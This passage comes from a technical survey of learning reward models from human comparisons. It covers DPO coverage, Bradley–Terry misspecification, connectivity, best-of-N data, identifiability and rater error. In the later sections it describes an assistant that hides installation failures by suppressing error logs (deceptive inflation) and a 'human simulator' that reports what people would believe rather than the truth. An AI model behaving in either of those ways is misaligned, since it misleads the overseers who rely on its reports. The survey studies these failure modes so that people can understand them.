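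*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference affects how much coverage each method needs. Its counterexample has three possible answers. The starting chatbot gives the first two with probability 50% each and never gives the third, so the third appears in no comparison. If the first two are equally good, the starting chatbot fits the labels perfectly. Chatbots with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, or 5%, 5% and 90%, fit them just as well, because DPO depends only on the ratio between the first two. An online method would apply an infinite penalty to the third answer as soon as the chatbot wrote it. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even when its implied scores are almost exactly right on the answers the starting chatbot gives.

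DPO has a guarantee only if the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ stays below some limit for every policy $\pi$, a condition called *global coverage*. For the online method, limiting the ratio for policies close to the starting chatbot in KL divergence is enough. In both cases the loss is at most a constant times the limit times $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the scores' mean squared error on the starting chatbot's answers.

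The online guarantee requires bounded scores, and it can still be very weak. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem allows a divergence of up to 20. A chatbot within that limit can spend a tenth of its output on an answer that the starting chatbot would give with probability about $10^{-88}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio between the two chatbots' probabilities can grow exponentially, so they assume it is reasonably small.

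They also added the online penalty to DPO, using unlabelled new answers. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence from the starting chatbot fell from 69 to 49.

Features can extend coverage to answers that nobody compared. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, three answers have the features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. If raters prefer the second to the first, a linear model ranks the third higher still, because the step from the second to the third is the same as the step from the first to the second. This ranking is correct if the true score is linear in these features, but wrong if raters prefer a balance of the two. Comparisons between the first two answers can't distinguish these cases.

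### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

So far the labels have followed the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Each record contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For a given prompt, let $W(y,y')$ be the probability of a record in which $y$ beats $y'$. For any pair of answers, the data then encode one number, the share of records in which $y$ wins:

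$$\omega(y,y') = \frac{W(y,y')}{W(y,y')+W(y',y)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model can represent these shares exactly when there is a positive function $h$ such that the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ equal $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$. The score is then $\ln h$. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Under the model, the three odds must multiply to 1, because each value of $h$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Here they multiply to 8, so no set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

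Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition on how the data arise. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, the model holds and the score is

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

Conversely, whenever the model holds, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same shares. Developers who create comparisons by pairing a strong system's answers with a weak system's satisfy the independence condition by design, but their reward model then learns how the two systems differ. Suppose the strong system uses headings in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 20%, and that headings are unrelated to everything else. By the formula, having a heading contributes $\ln(0.6/0.2)$ to the score and lacking one contributes $\ln(0.4/0.8)$, so a heading raises the score by $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ points, whether or not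 anybody likes headings. If developers instead produce the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two answers are not independent, so the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong.

When the model is wrong, the fit still converges to something definite. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

$$\text{average over compared pairs of } D\big(\omega(y,y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big),$$

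where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $D$ is the KL divergence between the two win probabilities. With unlimited data, the learner finds the scores with the smallest average divergence, the *projection* of the real preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

The projection therefore depends on which pairs developers collect, even if the raters' preferences stay the same. In the cyclic example, if all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% everywhere. If raters almost never compare C with A, the best fit puts A about 0.7 points above B and B about 0.7 above C. It predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although raters prefer C two times out of three.

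Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence on synthetic preferences, which they had altered so that no scores could represent them but the projection stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error relative to the projected scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 for unaltered preferences.

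Raters who weigh several objectives, such as speed and safety in driving, may find two options incomparable because each is better on one objective. A common practice is to discard such judgements as irrational. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead treat "incomparable" as a fourth label, alongside the two preferences and indifference. They prove that no model with sensible behaviour in extreme cases then has a loss that is *convex* in the utility differences. Without convexity, a learner that improves step by step may get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Their error bound accordingly includes a term that more data doesn't remove.

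### Margin and connectivity

A reward model used for ranking only needs to get the order right. Pukdee and colleagues call the true score difference between two answers the *margin*. If the estimated difference is off by less than the margin, the order is correct, so a larger margin allows a larger error.

The size of the error depends on *connectivity*, which generalises the coverage measures of the linear model. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of scoring functions that the learner considers, and $Q$ the distribution of answers on which developers will test it. For a scoring function $f$, let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the scores it gives to the two answers in a pair. The connectivity is

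$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over the test answers}}.$$

$\lambda$ measures how visible two candidates' disagreement on the test answers is in the training data, for the pair for which it is least visible. If two candidates predict the same differences on every training comparison but disagree on the test answers, $\lambda$ is zero. In the linear model with suitably scaled test features, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, so it is zero when politeness never varies. If each answer has a separate score, $\lambda$ measures how well the comparisons link the answers together, and it is zero when the answers fall into unconnected groups.

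If the true scores belong to $\mathcal H$ and the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with high probability

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\text{margin}|\ge k\big) - \frac{D_0\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\lambda}\right],$$

where $D_0$ is a constant and Comp measures how easily functions in $\mathcal H$ can fit noise, which shrinks as the data grow. To see why, pick any threshold $k$. The learner can misorder a pair only if the margin is below $k$ or the estimation error is above $k$. The chance of the latter is at most the average squared error divided by $k^2$, and that average is at most proportional to $\text{Comp}/\lambda$. If 90% of test pairs differ by at least one point and the second term is 4% at $k=1$, the accuracy is at least 86%. If the connectivity were a tenth as large, the second term would be 40% and the bound at that threshold would be no better than a coin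 toss.

Because $\lambda$ is the worst case over all pairs of candidates, enlarging the class can lower $\lambda$ but never raise it. A network that can score unseen answers in any way has zero connectivity once the test includes enough of them. A useful guarantee for a flexible network must therefore rely on the network's bias towards some functions over others, which the bound does not take into account. A simplicity prior could help here if the true scores are simple.

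In synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. Choosing rejected answers to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. They took 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. For each dataset, they trained a linear scorer on the internal features of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four scorers on the same UltraFeedback comparisons.

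| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Training on a different dataset lowered performance by four to eight percentage points. SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and it did better than both safety datasets. UltraFeedback had the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, and it performed best.

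The pattern agrees with the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory quantities. HH-RLHF had larger margins and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but scored 0.8 points lower, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The test labels also came from another reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, so the experiment measures agreement with that model. The bound contains unspecified constants, so one can't convert a connectivity of 0.0003 into a guaranteed accuracy.

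### Comparisons made by picking the best of several answers

Developers often create comparisons by generating $N$ answers, choosing the best and pairing it with a random other answer or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which scores this produces. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a fresh random draw. If $F(y)$ is the share of answers that are no better than $y$, and each single answer is rare, the learned score is approximately

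$$(N-1)\ln F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

This puts the answers in the right order, but the score depends only on an answer's rank among the generated answers, not on how much better it is than another. With $N=2$, an answer at the 90th percentile leads one at the 45th by 0.7 points, and with $N=9$ it leads by 5.5, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. The size of the lead matters in the optimisation step because it determines how far the chatbot will move despite the penalty.

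In the versions that developers use, the chosen answer always beats the rejected one, so the learner can keep lowering its loss by increasing every margin without limit. If the scores are bounded and the rejected answer is picked at random, the result approaches that of the simple version as $N$ grows. If the rejected answer is the worst, the result approaches that of a version in which the rejected answer is the worst of a separately drawn set of $N$ answers.

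A larger $N$ increases the margins in proportion but can reduce connectivity exponentially, because the best answer appears in nearly every comparison and middling answers are rarely compared with each other. On synthetic data, a large $N$ was better with few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons onwards, $N=2$ did at least as well, and at 131,072 its accuracy was up to 10% higher than with $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts, a large $N$ also helped when data were scarce, but a small $N$ never did better, even with more comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less there because the test comparisons are less varied. With $N=16$, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N=2$, so the larger $N$ needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated answers.

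The margin between two answers increases with the share of generated answers that fall between them in quality, so the choice of generated answers also matters. On a safety dataset, accuracy improved most when the researchers included more low-scoring answers, which lie between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

### Why low average error is not enough

A reward model can have a low error on held-out data and still be unsafe to optimise, which is partly why the coverage conditions matter. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a reward model has a low error on the data distribution but leads to a policy with high *regret*, the loss relative to the best policy. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the distribution shift that optimisation causes.

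*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed test error, some data distributions still allow high regret. A simplified setting with a single prompt illustrates how both can be true.

Suppose that every answer has a probability of at least $m$ in the data, and that the learned scores have an average absolute error of $\varepsilon$. The errors on the chatbot's chosen answer and on the best answer add up to at most $\varepsilon/m$. The chosen answer's learned score is at least as high as the best answer's, so its true score can be lower by at most the sum of these errors. The regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon/m$, which approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

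Now suppose the average error is fixed first, at 0.001 for instance. All ordinary answers have a true score of 0.5, and one harmful answer, which makes up one in 1,000 answers in the data, has a true score of 0. A reward model that scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the harmful one a score of 1 has an average error of 0.001. A chatbot that maximises the learned score gives the harmful answer every time, which is the worst possible outcome. Only 0.2% of random pairs include the harmful answer, so accuracy on held-out comparisons would hardly reveal the problem. The same outcome is possible with a smaller error if the harmful answer is rarer.

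The positive result is of no practical use for text, because it requires an error smaller than the probability of the least likely answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so that probability is at most $10^{-470}$.

A penalty for straying from the starting policy helps if it is strong enough. With penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. In the example, the harmful answer's share rises from 0.1% to 0.3% for $\beta=0.5$, to 13% for $\beta=0.1$ and to 96% for $\beta=0.05$. Raising $\beta$ reduces this risk but also limits how much the chatbot improves where the reward model is right. A later section covers experiments that measure this overoptimisation.

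### How much data large problems require

One way to avoid the mismatch is to train and use the learner on the same kind of choice. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that must pick a good answer from $k$ candidates written by a fixed chatbot. The learner trains on similar sets of candidates, each labelled good or bad. If at least 10% of the chatbot's answers to every prompt are good, 47 candidates include a good one with 99% probability.

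Whether the learner can find the true reward rule depends on the *alignment dimension* of the class of reward rules. This is the largest number $d$ of answer pairs such that, for each of the $2^d$ ways to label one answer in every pair good and the other bad, some rule in the class agrees with all the labels. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, if the true rule belongs to the class, learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite.

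The class of all computable rules has infinite dimension, because a program can contain any finite list of verdicts. So no single number of examples is enough for every computable target. This is consistent with the MDL bound, in which the required number depends on the target's length. Developers who don't know that length therefore can't tell in advance how many examples they need.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, reaches more pessimistic conclusions in a different setting. People and AI systems exchange messages until, with probability above $1-\delta$, their estimates of some objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For one person, one system and one task with $D$ possible states, a number of messages of order

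$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

is enough, even if both sides start with different priors. A task that involves 100 yes-or-no details has about $10^{30}$ states, so this is hopeless in practice. Nayebi also gives a lower bound, according to which no protocol can avoid the cost when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Noisy messages and limited computing power add further exponential slowdowns.

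Two assumptions account for most of the difficulty with large $D$. The first is that the agents have different priors. Nayebi cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents with a common prior need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, regardless of the number of states. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that is 1,000 up to a constant factor. The second is that the states have no structure, so agreement about one state implies nothing about another.

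The number of comparisons needed also depends on the structure of the preferences. Linking $D$ unrelated answers into a single chain takes at least $D-1$ comparisons. If the score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, comparisons along $d$ suitably varied directions are enough, and the MDL bound depends on the length of the rule but not on $D$. Nayebi's bounds therefore apply fully only to preferences that have no short description in terms the learner already has. For other preferences, the obstacle is getting comparisons with enough coverage.

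## Whether feedback determines the preferences behind it

With enough comparisons of the right kinds, a learner can predict every label. But even if it could also correctly predict what a person would do in every possible situation, it might still be unable to determine what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that complete knowledge of behaviour does not determine preferences, and that favouring short explanations doesn't fix this. They prove part of their case and argue the rest informally, and the dispute is mostly about the informal part.

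### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. This behaviour, called the *policy* $\pi$, specifies an action for every situation. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with the policy if $p(R)=\pi$.

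Labelling answers is also behaviour, so the model applies to the rater who believes that glass flows. The table lists five planner–reward pairs that produce the same labels. The last two columns give the answer a system would choose if it maximised the reward.

| Planner | Reward | Choice on the glass question | Choice where the rater knows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks what seems best, given the rater's beliefs | High for correct answers | Correct answer | Correct answer |
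| Always picks the highest reward | 1 for the answer this rater would pick, 0 for the other | Myth | Correct answer |
| Always picks the lowest reward | −1 for the answer this rater would pick, 0 for the other | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
| Ignores the reward and produces these labels | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
| Picks what seems worst, given the rater's beliefs | High for incorrect answers | Myth | Incorrect answer |

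The labels support all five explanations equally, though most people would call the top row the right one. Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because it can always be paired with a planner that ignores it. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

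In a smaller example from Armstrong, an agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and from then on it presses another. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch coerces it. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. The description of the agent's algorithm is complete, so further observation can't show which explanation is right.

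### Why favouring short explanations does not help

A simplicity prior is the usual remedy when many explanations fit the feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not rule out the explanations in the three middle rows of the table, which they call degenerate.

Take the shortest compatible pair and suppose that its description has $K$ bits. A program can generate this pair, apply the planner to the reward and so obtain the behaviour $\pi$. A few more instructions then turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs:

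- For the planner that ignores the reward, return $\pi$ whatever the reward is, and set the reward to zero.
- For the planner that maximises, give 1 to the action that $\pi$ takes in each situation and 0 to all others.
- For the planner that minimises, do the same and put a minus sign before both the planner and the reward.

These instructions have a fixed length, so each degenerate pair takes at most $K+c$ bits. The constant $c$ depends on the programming language, but not on the person or on how many bits it takes to describe their behaviour.

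Adding two minus signs to the top row of the table gives the bottom row, so the length of any pair differs from that of its mirror image by at most $c$ bits. Simplicity is therefore of little help in distinguishing a person who wants something from a person who wants the opposite and always acts against that desire.

More data can't distinguish between the compatible pairs, because they all give the observed behaviour the same probability. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't solve this problem, since it guarantees only good predictions.

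### Whether the intended pair is longer

The argument so far proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, assuming only that the language can express the wrapping instructions briefly. The further claim that the intended pair is far from the minimum is a conjecture, for which Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons.

The intended pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes. It can be used to calculate how far a person's choice falls short of the best one in every situation. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person must specify how strong this effect is and, for example, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. With the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is either zero in every situation or the same in every situation.

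They also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in another, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Picking one decomposition therefore seems to add information that the behaviour does not contain. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

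In the 2018 reviews of the paper for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, and noted that the constant had no upper limit. The reviewer expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after the authors' response.

Critics have made the more basic objection that, although the intended pair may be complicated, human behaviour is too, so the pair should be compared with the shortest program that generates this behaviour. That program may itself work by applying the intended planner to the intended reward. Every degenerate pair would then have to contain the intended pair plus some extra code, which would make it slightly longer. The proof does not rule this out. The critics add that reasoning like the proof's would also undermine Occam's razor in physics, since one can repackage a theory's laws and initial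 conditions in silly ways that predict the same events.

Defenders reply that a physicist who wants predictions loses nothing if the division between laws and initial conditions is odd. The division between preferences and biases does matter, they say, because a system will maximise the preferences it infers. They also think somebody would probably have noticed if behaviour determined people's biases in some simple way.

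Neither side has measured the description lengths, so the conjecture remains open. Even if the critics are right, the intended pair is at most $c$ bits shorter than the degenerate ones, and it is shorter than the pair with both parts negated only by the bits needed to encode two minus signs.

### Three ways to escape the result

As with the universal prior, one could invent a language that makes the desired explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, but such a language is not reasonable in their sense if it makes the wrapping instructions long. A more serious candidate is the language of a learner pretrained on human text, which might shorten the intended pair considerably. But the wrapping instructions would still be short in that language, so the degenerate pairs would also remain close to the minimum length.

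One could look for the shortest account of the whole physical person, including the brain and its history, and expect the preferences to appear as one component. That account would probably have many interacting components, none of them marked as the reward. Someone would still have to decide which ones a machine should serve and which it should treat as limitations. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related idea, treating apparent biases as optimal behaviour in our ancestors' environment, and object that it equates human goals with evolution's goals.

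The remedy Armstrong and Mindermann favour is to add assumptions about people. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share some *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs themselves, but near-copies remain, such as a planner that is perfectly rational except on one topic.

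How much one has to assume depends on the disputed length. If the intended pair is $g$ bits longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, then at most about $2^g$ compatible pairs are no longer than it, up to a constant factor, so roughly $g$ bits of assumptions could single it out. If $g$ is 20, those assumptions would fit in a sentence fragment, but if $g$ is in the millions, they would amount to a detailed account of human psychology.

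The proof measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program. In an introduction to Armstrong's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof does not clearly carry over to the regularisation that machine-learning engineers use, though he finds it suggestive. Standard reward modelling avoids the ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that raters pick the better answer, apart from random slips that follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

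### What an ideal rater leaves open

If that assumption is true, feedback determines nearly everything a developer needs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks with many steps, in which raters compare whole sequences of actions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the result for comparisons. Unlimited comparisons fix the total reward of every possible sequence up to a constant, just as they fix the scores of single answers. The constant makes no difference to which policy is best.

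The reward of each single step may stay unknown. Suppose that a household robot gets five extra points for entering the kitchen and loses five for leaving it. Over any run that starts and ends outside the kitchen, the changes cancel, so comparisons of complete runs can't reveal them. In general, one can add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state (zero at states that end the task) and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. This transformation, *potential shaping*, never changes the best policy.

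Skalse and colleagues give a general test of whether data are sufficient for a given purpose. They group together all reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient if all the rewards in each group lead to the same result for that purpose. One kind of feedback is less ambiguous than another if its groups subdivide the other's.

Suppose a rater who never makes mistakes prefers A to B and B to C. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit these preferences, but so do rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Both sets favour A, so the ambiguity does no harm if A is available. It matters if a system must choose between B and a coin toss that yields A or C. The toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the system should choose B under the first set and the toss under the second. Asking the rater to compare B with the toss would rule out one of the sets. Combining two kinds of feedback can therefore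 narrow the possibilities, because only rewards that fit both remain.

Random slips can be informative too, because how often raters slip indicates the size of the gap between the options. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), the usual model may fail to identify an equivalent reward when raters never slip, when sequences can differ in length, or when raters see only single steps.

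Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge short clips by the reward collected in them. For example, an agent might start four steps from its goal and lose a point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The total reward in each clip is −2, so the usual model predicts a 50% split. If people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best course of action, the agent in the second clip has wasted four points, and the same logistic formula predicts a 98% preference for the first. On preferences that Knox and colleagues collected in a simple grid world, this alternative model predicted people's choices better and led to better policies. However, it assumes that raters can recognise the best course of action.

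More kinds of feedback don't remove the need for such assumptions, because ratings, demonstrations and even people's comments on their own mistakes are all behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the complete policy.

### When the rater is wrong

In the running example, the assumption of a fixed Bradley–Terry planner is false. If raters' false beliefs decide 5% of the labels and raters make no other errors, a model that has learned rule 3, "prefer the answer that the rater takes to be correct", predicts every new label, while one that has learned rule 1, "prefer the correct answer", predicts 95% of them. A developer who picks the model that is more accurate on held-out labels will therefore discard the rule 1 model, which is the one the designers wanted.

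Lang and colleagues analyze what happens when raters misjudge because they can't see everything. In their model, a rater sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and compares expected rewards under that belief. If what happened fully determines the observation, standard training learns how good each course of events *looks* to the rater.

In one example, an assistant has to install some graphics software and can suppress error messages. A rater who sees an empty log doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. If the rater thinks an empty log conceals a failure 20% of the time, they value it at $0.2\times(-6)=-1.2$. They then prefer the hidden failure to the visible one about 98% of the time, although the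 hidden failure is worse. The rater would usually prefer the visible failure only if they put the chance of concealment above five in six.

Lang and colleagues prove that such errors take a limited number of forms. Let $V$ be a policy's true average value and $V_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it appears to the rater. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates outcomes and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

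$$V_{\text{obs}} = V + E^+ - E^-.$$

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the first has a higher $V_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $V$ than the second, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or its $E^-$ is lower, which they call *overjustification*. Neither term implies an intention to deceive. An assistant overjustifies, for example, if it fills the log with details that the rater doesn't want to read, because the rater would otherwise suspect that it had done nothing.

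A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the assistant hides failures would discount empty logs by the right amount, and the problem would disappear. But raters rarely know this about a system that is still in training.

### Modelling what the rater believes

If a learner were given the rater's beliefs, it could treat each label as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. A preference for an empty log would then be evidence that the rater dislikes failures.

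This correction has limits even when the rater's beliefs are known exactly. Lang and colleagues show that feedback then determines the total rewards only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, the set of reward changes that average to zero in the rater's expectations for every observation. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The labels therefore fix only an average of the rewards for the two cases, so a reward function can greatly overvalue suppressing messages and still fit the labels perfectly.

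In simulations with an artificial rater, the corrected method found the best policy in three of four cases in which standard training did not. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. Without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that people think in terms of a few features. Each feature has a weight, which the learner has to find, and the rater's verdict is the weighted sum of the features the rater *believes* to be present.

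One of their examples concerns computer code with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A rater judges four pieces of code and believes that their features are

$$(0,1,0,1),\quad (0,0,1,1),\quad (0,3,0,2),\quad (0,0,0,1).$$

The last piece contains a vulnerability that the rater missed. The first number is zero in all four cases, so the verdicts don't depend on the weight for vulnerabilities. A reward function that favours vulnerable code fits the verdicts as well as one that penalises it.

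Suppose the rater also judges a piece of code with the believed features $(1,0,0,1)$, in which they do notice a vulnerability. The five verdicts then determine all four weights, even though the rater still misreads one piece of code. This resembles the coverage condition for linear reward models, except that the features must vary in the rater's beliefs.

For the glass question, the same method would recover rule 1. The learner would know that the rater believes the myth and would find that the rater consistently favours what they believe to be correct. But the learner must obtain the belief model, which is part of the planner. Lang and Forré point out that one could always use a single feature called "goodness", but knowing the belief model would then amount to already knowing the reward.

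They relax the requirement so that the assumed model need not match the rater's, as long as it can represent every combination of rewards and verdicts that the rater's model can. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, and its success would depend on whether those representations contain the rater's concepts and mistaken beliefs in a usable form.

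### Raters with limited attention

Raters can also see everything and still overlook what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting the log odds of a label be

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would find on careful reflection. The multiplier $\beta$ stands for the attention that the comparison receives, and $\eta$ for a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format. An even split of labels can mean that two answers are equally good. It can also mean that one is much better for a reason that few raters notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

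Variation in attention between comparisons can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B and A to C with log odds of 0.4 each, but B to C with log odds of 2, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The better answer therefore wins about 60%, 60% and 88% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B above A, because B beats C so often.

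A more flexible model would not solve this. Xing proves that for *any* reward function, some choice of default tendencies reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applied to comparisons. Even without default tendencies, any rewards that agree with the majority choice in each comparison can fit if the amounts of attention are chosen to match. Low attention also makes labels less informative. The number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows at least in proportion to $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, so halving the attention quadruples it.

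Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, cyclic preferences, which no set of scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more in fewer than one case in 100. The misfit is only 0.0034 bits per vote, and the result weakens when ties count as half a win. Xing acknowledges that the cycles could also come from pooling different people and prompts.

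Response times might separate close calls from overlooked differences. Xing analysed an experiment by other researchers in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was nearer to a target angle. Xing calculated that a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, whereas the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Judging angles differs from judging answers, but annotation platforms could easily record response times.

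### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

A system may know things that its raters don't. In the installation example, the assistant has seen the error message. The rater could give accurate feedback if the assistant reported the error truthfully, so one might train the assistant to answer questions about what happened.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe the difficulty with this in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. People can check the system's answers only where they know the truth or think they do. Two strategies do well in training based on these checks. The *direct translator* reports what the system's own model of the world contains, while the *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Their reports agree wherever people judge correctly and differ where the evidence misleads people. These strategies are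 rules 1 and 3 applied to reports. Lang and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved.

Whether a length penalty would favour the direct translator depends on how the learner represents human beliefs. People's beliefs are mostly true, so the shortest way to describe them may be to start from the truth and add what people miss or misunderstand. The human simulator would then contain the direct translator and be longer, so the penalty would favour the direct translator.

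On the other hand, a system that has learned to predict human text probably has a compact representation of what people believe. Its own knowledge of the world may not correspond simply to human concepts, in which case translating it takes many bits. The translation may get longer as the system's understanding departs further from ours, while the description of human beliefs stays about the same length. A length penalty would then favour the simulator.

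Even in the hopeful case, mistakes in the labels cancel the direct translator's advantage in length, as they do for rule 1. If the direct translator is 1,000 bits shorter and the learner assumes a random error rate of one label in 100, about 150 labels that reflect false beliefs are enough to cancel that advantage. That is fewer than one label in 1,000 in a set of 160,000.

The length penalty can help only if the training questions are almost free of shared human errors and the direct translator is shorter than the simulator. One way to get closer to the first condition is to have people examine some cases much more carefully, so that their labels are right where ordinary raters would be wrong. These labels would count against a simulator of ordinary raters, but training could still produce a simulator of the careful raters.

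### Several raters treated as one

The discussion so far has assumed one rater with one set of preferences. Developers usually pool labels from many people and don't include who gave which label in the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input, including the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed and momentary lapses.

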